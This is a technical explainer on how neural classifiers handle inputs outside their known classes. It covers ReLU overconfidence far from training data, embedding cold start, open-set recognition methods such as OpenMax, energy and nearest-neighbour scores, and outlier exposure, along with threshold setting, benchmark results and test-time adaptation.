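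For networks with biases, the proof also divides the possible inputs into regions. At any given input, each ReLU is either on (passing its number through) or off (giving zero). As long as no ReLU switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a fixed linear function of the input plus a constant. The switches divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear functions. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. A straight path outwards from the origin therefore cannot leave a region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

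In that last region, multiplying the input x by a factor α gives class k the logit

sₖ = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The class with the largest value of vₖ · x pulls ahead of the rest, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Its probability is 1 divided by 1 plus a sum of exponentials of minus those leads, so it approaches one.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical vₖ in the same region, because their logits could then stay equal however large the input becomes. Hein and colleagues consider identical vₖ very unlikely in a normally trained network. The input must also be able to grow without limit. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly for the lead.

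Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, does not prevent the effect. If the constant is 10, the logits of 10 and 0 become 1 and 0 and the confidence falls back to 73%, but another tenfold increase in the input returns it to 99.995%.

A radial basis function network behaves differently. Each hidden unit responds most strongly to inputs near one training example, and its response fades to zero with distance. Far from all the examples, the logits become equal, so a cat-dog classifier gives each class a probability of 50%. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and gave it as evidence that classifiers need not be highly confident far from the training data.

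They also took images of random noise and searched for the smallest factor by which the brightness values had to be multiplied to bring a network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had brightness values above the permitted maximum. When the team reduced these values to the maximum, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. However, these images are peculiar, because after a 28-fold increase about 96% of the values in a noise image are at the maximum, which makes it almost entirely white.

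### What the theorem leaves out

A photograph of an unlisted skin disease has the same range of brightness as the training photographs, and much the same skin, lighting and background, so it is not far from the training data in the theorem's sense. The theorem therefore does not predict how a network will respond to it, or to an airplane in an ordinary photograph. Errors on such images depend on which features the network has learned.

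Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that the far-away result has made people too pessimistic about softmax. Images, text and audio all have limited ranges, and a digit with its brightness turned up is arguably still a digit. If bias is ignored, a logit is the length of the feature vector, times the length of the class's weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. An unknown image tends to contain few of the patterns that the network's filters respond to, which makes the feature vector shorter. The patterns it does contain tend to be in unusual combinations, which widens the angle. Both changes usually lower the confidence. For example, suppose two classes have weight vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions. A feature vector of length 4 that points exactly along one of them gives a confidence of 99.97%.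 If the feature vector is half as long and 60 degrees off, the confidence drops to 88%.

Their most thorough test used digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-or-white pixels. They gave a trained network more than 100 million random patterns and collected those with the highest confidence. The patterns were noisy, but all had features that resembled parts of digits. On standard image tests, they reported AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 for softmax confidence, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They attributed more of the remaining errors to features shared by known and unknown images than to excessive confidence far from the training data.

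The measurements by Hein and colleagues are consistent with this milder view. Their digit network averaged 99% confidence on new images of digits and 65% on pictures of clothing. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% on CIFAR-10 images and 80% on pictures of house numbers. Confidence falls on unknowns, but 80% is still a high probability for a class that cannot be right.

The theorem also depends on the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) notes that it does not apply to networks with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers in a layer separately for each input, so that an extremely large input no longer produces extremely large logits. Batch normalisation, which relies on averages from the training data, does not prevent this. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable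 Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result for infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a class. One normalised layer keeps their expected output within a fixed limit, however far the input lies from the data. But a limit on the logits can still allow high confidence, since a gap of 10 between the logits of two classes already gives 99.995%.

Many newer networks replace ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU, which the theorem does not cover. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) warns against guessing how these networks behave. The GELU network tested in the paper diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit keeps growing in one direction and flattens out in the other.

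A designer can also add an output that is guaranteed to exceed the others far from the training data. Rashid and colleagues gave their network an extra class whose logit depends on the squares of the features, with positive weights. If the features grow tenfold, the ordinary logits grow about tenfold and the extra one about a hundredfold. Like the theorem, this guarantee applies only far from the training data. To detect unknown inputs closer to it, they had to train the extra class on a separate collection of images.

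### Fixed lists on the input side

A network may also accept only a fixed list of items as input. Networks calculate with numbers, so a program that handles words, customers or products usually stores an *embedding table*, with a row of learned numbers for each item. Training adjusts a row only when its item appears in the data. Rocha and colleagues note that a network that represents each entity by numbers fitted to that entity has no basis for answering questions about a new one.

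Older language systems typically had a vocabulary of the most frequent words, perhaps 50,000, and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" token. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take Zelporin at night and never to combine it with Norvatex. If neither of these invented drug names is in the vocabulary, the network receives the same token for both and cannot distinguish the drugs, or even detect that there are two. A translation system that outputs "unknown" also loses the word's spelling, unless another part of the program copies it from the original.

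*Subword units* removed this failure. A popular method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. Common words end up as single units, and rare ones stay in pieces. "Zelporin" might become "Zel", "por" and "in". If the starting list contains all 256 possible bytes, the system can represent any name, so the two drugs in the leaflet remain distinct.

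A model can spell a name without having any information about what it refers to. The rows for "Zel", "por" and "in" reflect the other words that contained those pieces. This sometimes helps, as when a new drug's name ends in "-mab", like the names of many older antibody drugs. It can also mislead when the pieces are unrelated to the thing named, as with a software company called Applewood. A language model can copy a new name and use any facts about it in the surrounding text, but other facts have to come from training or an outside source. Subwords also removed a useful warning, because an "unknown" token showed for certain that a word was missing from the list, whereas a new name split into pieces looks like any other rare word.

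Recommendation systems still have the older problem, which engineers call *cold start*. A simple system has a row of numbers for each customer and each film, and predicts how much a customer will like a film by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A customer with the row (2, 1) and a film with (1.5, −0.5) give a score of 3 − 0.5, or 2.5. A film released today has no row, so the system cannot calculate a score. If the row is filled with random numbers, the system can calculate scores, but they are meaningless until ratings arrive, and a film that starts with low scores may get few recommendations and therefore few ratings.

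A common remedy is to calculate a new film's row from a description of the film, such as its genre, director and cast. The film can then have a sensible score on its first day. But two new films with the same description get the same score, however different they are, and a description that uses a fixed list of genres cannot represent a new genre.

Discontinued products cause the same problem as the airline's dropped route. Their rows stay in the table, so the system can keep recommending them.

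## How can a system recognise that an input is none of the things it knows?

A classifier has to choose one of the classes it knows, so a system needs a separate calculation to decide whether an input belongs to any of them. Nearly every method computes a score for the input and rejects it if the score falls beyond a threshold. The score may measure, for example, how common similar inputs were in training or how strongly the input activates any class. Each score works only if unknown inputs differ from known ones in what it measures.

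### Novelty detection

The oldest methods ignore class labels and model the known data as a whole. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point x where the probability density of normal data, p(x), is no higher than a threshold τ. This relies on what they call the concentration assumption, that most normal data occupy a small, bounded part of the space of possible inputs. Unknowns can fall anywhere else and need not resemble each other.

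A *kernel density estimate* places a bell curve over each of the n training points and averages the curves:

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/h) φ((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here φ is the standard bell curve and h is its width, which the designer chooses. Suppose a biologist has measured four fish of one species, at 20, 21, 22 and 30 cm. If h is 1, a new fish of 21 cm has a density of 0.22 and one of 26 cm has a density of 0.00007. The detector flags the 26 cm fish even though its length lies between those of known fish. If h is 4, the densities are 0.075 and 0.050, so the two fish are hard to tell apart. The biologist has to choose h without any examples of other species.

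Nearest-neighbour methods use the distance from a new input to its k-th closest training point instead of a density. If k is 1, a fish of 30.5 cm looks normal because it is half a centimetre from the 30 cm specimen. But that specimen might be a mislabelled fish of another species. If k is 2, the distance is 8.5 cm and the detector flags the new fish. A larger k protects against stray training points, but it also makes the detector flag rare varieties that do belong to the species.

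Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, argued that estimating a whole density is harder than the task requires. Their *one-class support vector machine* only looks for a region that contains most of the data. The designer chooses ν, the share of normal inputs that may fall outside the region. A function Φ maps the m training points into a new space, where the method looks for a plane that separates most of them from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. It minimises

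½‖w‖² + (1/νm) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w · Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w sets the direction of the plane, ρ sets its offset, and ξᵢ measures how far point i falls on the wrong side. A new input x counts as normal if w · Φ(x) is at least ρ. With 1,000 training points and ν at 0.05, at most 50 fall outside. Some choices of Φ draw the boundary so tightly around the training points that the detector rejects ordinary new examples.

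All these methods depend on the measurements they start from. Ruff and colleagues point out that, in raw pixels, a white cat can be closer to a dog than to other cats. Large neural networks that model the density of images still have this problem. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) that an advanced density model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles could assign a higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures.

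Context can also make an ordinary value abnormal. A day below freezing is normal in Antarctica but not in the Amazon rainforest, and a model that pools temperatures from both places would miss the difference. For the same reason, a detector that checks one reading at a time would miss a machine that produces normal readings in an abnormal order.

### Open-space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition. It started from a weakness of the linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a plane. If the classifier learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds, it labels everything on the dogs' side of the plane "dog", even a raccoon, however far the input is from the training examples.

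They call the region far from any training data *open space*, and the cost of labelling it as known *open-space risk*. Let f(x) be 1 wherever the system labels an input "dog" and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. Then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Open-space risk is the share of the volume labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. Suppose the training data fill a ball with a tenth of the radius of S, and the plane passes through its centre. The risk is then 1 − (1/10)^d, where d is the number of features, which gives 99% for two features and 99.9% for three.

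A system could reduce this risk to almost nothing by accepting only inputs nearly identical to its training examples, but it would then reject most new dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising a sum:

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

R_E is the *empirical risk*, a measure of error on the training data, and λ sets its importance. Suppose a loose boundary has an open-space risk of 0.9 and an error of 0.02, while a tight one has 0.3 and 0.10. If λ is 1, the totals are 0.92 and 0.40, so the tight boundary is better. If λ is 10, they are 1.1 and 1.3, so the loose one is better. A designer can also set a hard limit, such as a maximum rate of false matches in face verification.

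Their method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first, so that "dog" covers only the slab between them. They argue that the slab's risk is negligible because it takes up a tiny fraction of the volume of a very large ball. But this compares the slab with the whole ball, while the formula above compares open space labelled "dog" with all space labelled "dog". By that formula, the slab's risk still approaches 1 because the slab extends without limit parallel to the planes, so keeping the risk low requires a boundary that closes on every side.

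The definition also treats all open space alike, because nobody knows where the unknowns will be. Scheirer and colleagues present this definition as one of several possibilities. But raccoons and foxes resemble dogs, while much of open space corresponds to no animal, so a system can have a low open-space risk and still accept most raccoons as dogs.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) adapted these ideas to neural networks. Its method, OpenMax, replaces a trained network's softmax step with one that also gives a score for "unknown". It relies on the assumption that an unknown image may produce a high logit for one class but will not reproduce that class's usual pattern of logits. For example, photographs of hammerhead sharks also tend to produce high logits for other sharks and large fish, and low ones for baseballs.

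The preparation takes three steps:

1. For each class, collect the training images that the network classifies correctly and average their logits. The result is the class's *mean activation vector*.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to the mean and keep the largest distances. Bendale and Boult kept 20.
3. Fit a *Weibull distribution*, a curve often used for extreme values, to those distances. It estimates the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for the class:

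W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

The fit determines τ, λ and κ, and W is zero for distances below τ. OpenMax then processes a new input as follows:

1. Rank the classes by logit and take the top α, which Bendale and Boult set to 10. Give the class in position i a weight of ωᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × W(dᵢ), where dᵢ is the input's distance from that class's mean. All other classes have a weight of 1.
2. Multiply each logit sᵢ by its weight. The total amount removed, Σ sᵢ(1 − ωᵢ), becomes the logit for "unknown".
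3. Apply softmax to the enlarged list. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a chosen threshold.

(The formula for the weight printed in the paper lacks the "1 −" in W, which would penalise close inputs instead of distant ones. The accompanying text describes the version given here.)

Suppose a network with ten classes gives two images the same logits: 10 for the top class, 4 for the next and 0 for the rest. Softmax gives the top class 99.7% both times. One image is far from both class means, with W at 0.99 and 0.95. The weights are 0.109 and 0.24, so the logits fall to 1.09 and 0.96. "Unknown" receives the remaining 11.95 and a probability of nearly 100%. The other image is close to the top class's mean, with W at 0.02, and far from the next one's, again at 0.95. Its top logit only falls to 9.82, "unknown" receives 3.22, and the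 top class keeps 99.8%. (Two images with identical logits would have identical distances, so real logits would have to differ somewhat among the lower classes.)

The transfer only makes sense for positive logits. If the top logit is −4 and its weight is 0.1, the revised logit is −0.4 and "unknown" receives −3.6 from it, so the correction makes the top class more probable.

Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk in logit space. The proof covers inputs far from the class means, but an unlisted species of shark may be close to the mean of a listed one, and they found that OpenMax was unlikely to reject images of such species. When they fitted the Weibull curve to more than 20 distances, OpenMax caught more unknowns but rejected too many known images. It also tended to reject known images containing several objects, such as a photograph of an agama lizard with a jeep in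 it. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude from later experiments that OpenMax was not much better than a good ordinary classifier.

### Scores computed from the logits

Simpler methods need no extra model. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the *maximum softmax probability*, rejecting an input if the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold. This assumes that a network spreads probability more evenly across the classes when an input is unknown. The *maximum logit* method skips the softmax step and uses the largest raw score, assuming that unknown inputs produce low scores for every class.

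Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits into a quantity they call *energy*:

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(sₖ/T)

Known inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses −E as its score and rejects inputs with a low score. When the temperature T is 1, its usual value, the score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, or log-sum-exp.

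The table shows all three scores for the cat and the airplane from the softmax example, and for a blurred photograph that could be of either a cat or a dog.

| Score | Formula | Cat (4, 0) | Airplane (−4, −8) | Blurred animal (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | maxₖ P(k) | 98.2% | 98.2% | 50% |
| Maximum logit | maxₖ sₖ | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Energy score | log Σₖ exp(sₖ) | 4.02 | −3.98 | 4.69 |

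The cat and the airplane have the same maximum softmax probability, but their energy scores differ by 8, so a threshold of 0 would separate them. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, which is 4 − 4.018 = −0.018 for the cat and −4 + 3.982 = −0.018 for the airplane. The subtraction cancels the overall level of the logits, which was the only difference between the two images. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

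The energy score is close to the maximum logit when one class dominates, as it does for the cat. The two differ more when many classes have logits close to the maximum. If a network with 1,000 classes gives an input a logit of 0 for every class, the input's energy score is log 1,000, or about 6.9. A second input with one logit of 6 and all others far below zero has an energy score of about 6, so it ranks as less familiar than the first by energy score but more familiar by maximum logit.

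Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to raise the energy score of known inputs. Each training step pushes up the correct class's logit and pushes down the others. Once the correct logit dominates the score, the score usually rises too. This is not guaranteed, because cross-entropy does not directly constrain the overall level of the logits.

An earlier method called ODIN uses temperature scaling, dividing the logits by a very high temperature. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) credits its success to bringing the score back towards the logits, which led others to use the logits directly. However, the division does not restore the logits' overall level, so at a temperature of 1,000 the cat and the airplane both get 50.1%. With many classes, a high temperature changes the comparison because the score then depends on the gap between the top logit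 and the average logit.

### Uncertain is not unknown

In the table, the blurred animal photograph has a low softmax probability and a high energy score, while the airplane has a high probability and a low energy score. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) sums up the general problem as "uncertain is not unknown". An input is uncertain if the system cannot decide between the listed classes, and unknown if none of them is right. A softmax threshold of 90% would reject the blurred animal, which is on the list, and accept the airplane, which is not.

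Rejecting uncertain inputs has a long history in machine learning. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 10 and asking a person has a loss of 1. If the top probability is 85%, answering has an expected loss of 1.5, so the system should ask. At 98.2%, the expected loss is only 0.18, so it should answer. This reasoning is sound if the probabilities are right, but softmax calculates them as though the correct answer must be on the list. The airplane's correct label is not on the list, so any label the system gives it will be wrong.

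Better calibration, which makes a network's probabilities match how often it is correct, does not solve this. *MetaMax* (2022) notes that conventional calibration methods also assume a closed set. They can ensure that a network is right on 98 of every 100 inputs it classifies with 98% confidence, provided those inputs belong to the listed classes.

The two kinds of rejection also call for different responses. A sharper photograph may let the system identify the blurred animal, but it won't help with the airplane. Bendale and Boult kept an uncertainty threshold in OpenMax alongside the "unknown" score because neither check replaces the other.

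### Distances in feature space

Two inputs can have the same logits but very different features, because each logit is a weighted sum. Some detectors therefore compare the features themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance relative to how much the features normally vary:

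M(x) = max_c [−(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here f(x) is the feature vector, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that is 2 units from the class average on the first feature alone scores −2²/4, or −1. An input that is 2 units away on the second feature alone scores −2²/0.25, or −16, because that feature hardly varies among known inputs.

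The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape in feature space. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds would produce class probabilities of the same form as softmax. But a network can have a softmax output without having Gaussian features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a statistical test to a network's features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

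Sun and colleagues instead return to nearest neighbours. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and score a new input z by its distance to the k-th closest training vector:

S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The CIFAR-10 experiments used k = 50. The method assumes only that unknown inputs lie farther from the training data than known inputs do, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the classes. It has to store the features of the training images, though modern software can search very large collections in milliseconds.

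Scaling the vectors discards their length, which Pearce and colleagues regarded as a useful sign of an unknown, but Sun and colleagues found the scaling essential to good results. What the length indicates also varies between networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe a detector, PostMax, that works best if unknowns have longer feature vectors, and point to other studies in which unknowns had shorter ones.

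Which of these distances works best depends on the kind of unknown. In tests by Sun and colleagues on one CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 9% of house numbers but 84% of photographs of places. The energy detector accepted 54% and 43%, and the nearest-neighbour detector 28% and 48%.

Lee and colleagues also measured distances in earlier layers of the network, which sometimes separated unknown inputs from known ones better than the last layer did. This is consistent with the evidence that training removes information from the final features. But combining layers requires a weight for each, and they chose these using validation examples.

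### Outlier exposure and the garbage class

The methods so far use only known data. *Outlier exposure*, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues, also trains the network on a large collection of images that belong to none of its classes. For a classifier with K classes, it minimises

average of [−log P(correct class)] over known images + λ × average of [−(1/K) Σₖ log P(k)] over outliers

The second part is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. If a cat-dog network gives an airplane probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%, the airplane adds 2.02 before it is multiplied by λ. At 50% each, it adds 0.69. The trained network should then give outliers a low maximum softmax probability.

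Training a network on collected outliers assumes that what it learns will carry over to other outliers, and to some extent it does. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. For CIFAR-10, the share of known images that a detector had to reject to catch 95% of unknowns fell from 35% to 9.5%. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 63% to 38.5%. Images distorted with noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

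Equal probabilities still leave the overall level of the logits free, since logits of 5 and 5 satisfy the outlier term as well as −5 and −5 do. Liu and colleagues instead add a penalty on the energy itself:

average of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The first average is over known images and the second over outliers. If m_in is −20 and m_out is −5, a known image with an energy of −18 adds 4 to its average, and an outlier with an energy of −8 adds 9. Training lowers the known image's energy and raises the outlier's. This constrains the level of the logits, which cross-entropy does not do, but only for images similar to those in the two collections.

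Zhu and colleagues report that outlier exposure often makes it harder to detect mistakes among the known classes. For example, a system trained to classify cats and dogs may become better at rejecting airplanes but worse at detecting when it has mistaken a cat for a dog.

An older approach gives the outliers a class of their own, often called "background" or "garbage". Suppose a cat-dog network has a garbage class trained on cars, furniture and buildings. It can learn that wheels and straight edges indicate garbage. A fox has neither, but it has fur and pointed ears, so the network is likely to label it a cat or a dog. Training with a garbage class has not taught the network to measure how far an input is from all its training data.

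A garbage class covers the examples somebody collected and inputs that resemble them. This can be enough in a factory where the same few foreign objects keep appearing on a conveyor belt. It is less promising when the unknowns are varied, because "each negative example is negative in its own way", a remark Scheirer and colleagues quote from earlier researchers. For example, adding foxes to the garbage class would help the system reject foxes, but might not help it much with raccoons.

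Boult and colleagues concluded that neither using a garbage class nor rejecting uncertain inputs is enough. They also considered the open-set methods available in 2019 inadequate, especially for deep networks, even though some provably limit open-space risk.

### COSTARR, a recent combination

The COSTARR method of Rabinowitz and colleagues combines class averages, features and logits. It works on a trained network and needs no outliers to compute its score. For an input x, it takes these steps:

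1. Find the class m with the highest logit.
2. Multiply each feature by its weight for that class. Join the original features F and the weighted features H into one long vector, C = (F, H).
3. Compare C with the average such vector for class m, μ_m, computed from training images that the network classified correctly. The similarity is ½(1 + cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so it runs from 0 to 1.
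4. Rescale the logit to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest logits from correctly classified training images, and multiply it by the similarity.

Suppose two inputs each have a rescaled logit of 0.8. One points in the same direction as the class average, so its similarity is 1 and its score is 0.8. The other is at 90 degrees to the average, so its similarity is 0.5 and its score is 0.4. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was only slightly higher for known images (8.96) than for the most confident unknowns (8.14), but the average COSTARR score was 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the unknowns.

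The method assumes that an unknown input will have either a weak logit or an unusual combination of features. Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret the score as the approximate probability that an input is known and its label is correct. This interpretation treats the rescaled logit as a probability, but the way it is calculated does not guarantee that it is one. The score can still rank inputs usefully. It also tends to reject known images that the network has misclassified, because it compares them with the average for the wrong class. Users would often want these images rejected.

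The combination helps some networks more than others. Rabinowitz and colleagues used a score, with a maximum of 1, that combines how well a system labels known images and how well it rejects unknown ones. With photographs of plants as the unknowns, an older network, ResNet-50, scored 0.746 using similarity of the original features alone and 0.773 with the full method. A newer network, Hiera, scored 0.854 and 0.856. Most of the benefit on Hiera therefore came from comparing features with a class average, which several earlier methods already did.

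### Choosing a threshold

The most common rule for setting the threshold uses only known data. A designer computes scores for, say, 1,000 known images that were not part of the training set, and sets the threshold to reject the 50 with the lowest scores. About 95% of future known inputs should then pass, if they resemble those 1,000. Using training images would make the threshold too strict, because a network usually fits them more closely than new ones. The rule controls how often the system rejects known inputs, but doesn't limit how many unknown ones it accepts.

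When unknown inputs are rare, even a 5% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unknown and the detector catches 70 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 known inputs, which is 495. Only 70 of the 565 rejected inputs, or 12%, are unknown, so reviewers may soon stop checking them carefully.

A second approach is to tune the system on a sample of images that stand in for the unknowns. Bendale and Boult tuned OpenMax this way, and Rabinowitz and colleagues set COSTARR's threshold with 10,000 known images and 10,000 from an unrelated collection. They then applied the same threshold to other unknowns. With ResNet-50, accuracy on known and unknown images together was 80% when the unknowns were plants, but 69% when they came from NINCO, a collection chosen to avoid any overlap with the known classes. A threshold that suits the stand-ins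 may therefore do worse on the unknowns the system meets later.

Scheirer and colleagues stress that the right threshold also depends on the application. If accepting an unknown input is 50 times as bad as rejecting a known one, the system should reject whenever the odds that the input is unknown exceed 1 to 50. Those odds depend on how common unknowns are. Suppose a certain score is three times as frequent among patients with a disease the system doesn't know as among other patients. If one patient in 200 has the disease, the odds are 3 to 199, or about 1 to 66, and the system should accept a patient with that score. If the disease spreads to one patient in 50, the odds become 3 to 49, or about 1 to 16, and the system should reject a patient with the same score.

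## How reliable is the recognition of unknowns, and can it be guaranteed?

To test a detector, researchers must decide what counts as unknown. If they hold out some classes of a dataset from training, the known and unknown images have the same size and source, so the detector has to rely on what the images show. If they take the unknowns from a different dataset, they get many more of them, but the detector can score well by responding to differences in resolution or style.

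Researchers call unknowns *near* if they resemble the known classes and *far* if they do not. For a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, garlic bread is a near unknown because hot dogs are one of those classes, while a close-up of cracked mud is a far unknown.

### Current scores

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, October 2026) compared a new detector with 15 others, none of which needs retraining or examples of unknowns. Four of the tests used held-out classes as the unknowns. The known classes were six digits from MNIST, six classes from CIFAR-10, 50 from CIFAR-100 and 20 from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on each test. The last column gives the share of known images that the nearest-neighbour detector rejected when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the unknowns.

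| Known classes | Nearest neighbours | Maximum softmax | Energy | Known images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 MNIST digits | 0.962 | 0.961 | 0.978 | 15% |
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | 0.874 | 0.855 | 0.848 | 59% |
| 50 from CIFAR-100 | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.821 | 54% |
| 20 from Tiny ImageNet | 0.727 | 0.717 | 0.737 | 69% |
| Average | 0.848 | 0.834 | 0.846 | 49% |

Nearest neighbours had the highest average AUROC of the 16 detectors, at 0.8485, but catching 95% of the unknowns would have meant rejecting about half of the known images. (Gursoy and Mansard call this figure FPR@95, but they use the reversed version of the measure.) The choice of classes affected the scores far more than the choice of detector. Maximum softmax, a baseline from 2016, came within 0.015 of the best average, while the nearest-neighbour score was more than 0.2 lower on Tiny ImageNet than on digits.

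The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to how hard unknowns are to detect. In a test where all ten CIFAR-10 classes were known, the softmax detector had to reject 47% of known images to catch 95% of the near unknowns, which came from Tiny ImageNet. To catch the same share of far unknowns, it had to reject 19% of known images for handwritten digits but 42% for photographs of places.

On ImageNet, the ranking of detectors also depended on the network. A detector called SCALE had the best AUROC on ResNet-50, at 0.89, but scored only 0.67 on ViT-B/16, which is a transformer, a newer type of network. A team that picks a detector from a published ranking should therefore check that the ranking was based on a similar network.

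Nobody had designed these unknowns to avoid detection. Gursoy and Mansard also tested photographs of known classes that they had altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. Their own detector, which combines three signals, had the highest average AUROC on each of the four networks, but only 0.62 to 0.72. They then altered the images to fool the detector as well, changing each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255. With the threshold set to reject 5% of known images, 86% to 99% of the altered images were both mislabelled and undetected under the most effective attack on each network.

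### Training with outliers on larger datasets

Small benchmarks can be misleading about how to train a network. For example, *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) combined five ways of training a network with five ways of scoring its outputs. Its main measure counts a known image as a success only if the system both accepts it and labels it correctly, so a system that separates known from unknown images perfectly but labels 80% of the known ones correctly scores 0.8.

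In the small tests, where the networks were trained on four known CIFAR-10 classes, all three methods that also trained on outliers beat ordinary training, by up to 5.9 percentage points. But on the hardest of three ImageNet tests, outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training under most scoring methods. The outliers in that test closely resembled the known classes, unlike those in the small tests.

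Outlier exposure rewards a network for giving every known class the same probability when the input is an outlier. If bias is ignored, the network can do this by shrinking the outlier's feature vector towards zero, which makes all the logits equal. When an outlier looks like a known class, the known class's features shrink too. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this *magnitude collapse*. They reproduced it with handwritten digits as the known classes and similar-looking letters as outliers. The two methods that shrink features accepted and correctly labelled between 58% and 89% of the 1s, compared with more than 96% of the digits that had no lookalike.

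Giving the outliers their own output class avoided the collapse. Suppose a network has ten known classes and one extra class, and training pushes the probability of the correct class above 99%. If the other ten logits are equal, the correct one must exceed them by at least ln 99 + ln 10, or about 6.9. If each unit of feature length adds 0.5 to this difference, the feature vector must be at least 13.8 long. Outliers also need long feature vectors because they now have a correct class, so the training loss doesn't favor shrinking them.

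Scoring this network with PostMax, which takes feature length into account, improved results by 8.3 percentage points on the hardest ImageNet test. This is better than the usual criticisms of a "garbage" class would suggest. However, the outliers and the unknowns both came from ImageNet, so the outliers may have prepared the network unusually well for the unknowns.

### Networks that keep learning in use

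Some networks keep adjusting to the unlabelled inputs they receive after deployment, a technique called *test-time adaptation*. This helps when known things start to look different, for example because a camera lens gets dirty. But the inputs may also include unknown classes, and the network might adapt to those as well.

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested how adapting a network to degraded images affects its recognition of unknowns. They used equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images (known) and house numbers (unknown), all degraded by noise, blur and similar effects. Without adaptation, the network labelled 81.7% of the known images correctly and had an AUROC of 0.78 for separating known from unknown images. Tent, which trains the network to be more confident about each batch, raised the accuracy to 85.3% but lowered the AUROC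 to 0.70. UniEnt, which increases confidence only on inputs that look known and reduces it on the rest, had an accuracy of 84.6% and an AUROC of 0.87.

A variant of UniEnt had a high AUROC, but rejecting unknowns still reduced its accuracy on known images. With a threshold chosen to balance these two goals, it caught 90% of the house numbers, but the share of known images that it accepted and labelled correctly fell from 84% to 65%.

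Results on degraded ImageNet photographs were much worse. With near unknowns from the ImageNet-O collection, UniEnt raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 18% to 36%, but its AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing. This test is unusually severe, because ImageNet-O consists of images selected because a ResNet-50 confidently mislabels them. Li and Shelhamer also found that the network became more confident about unknowns during a run of batches that contained nothing else.

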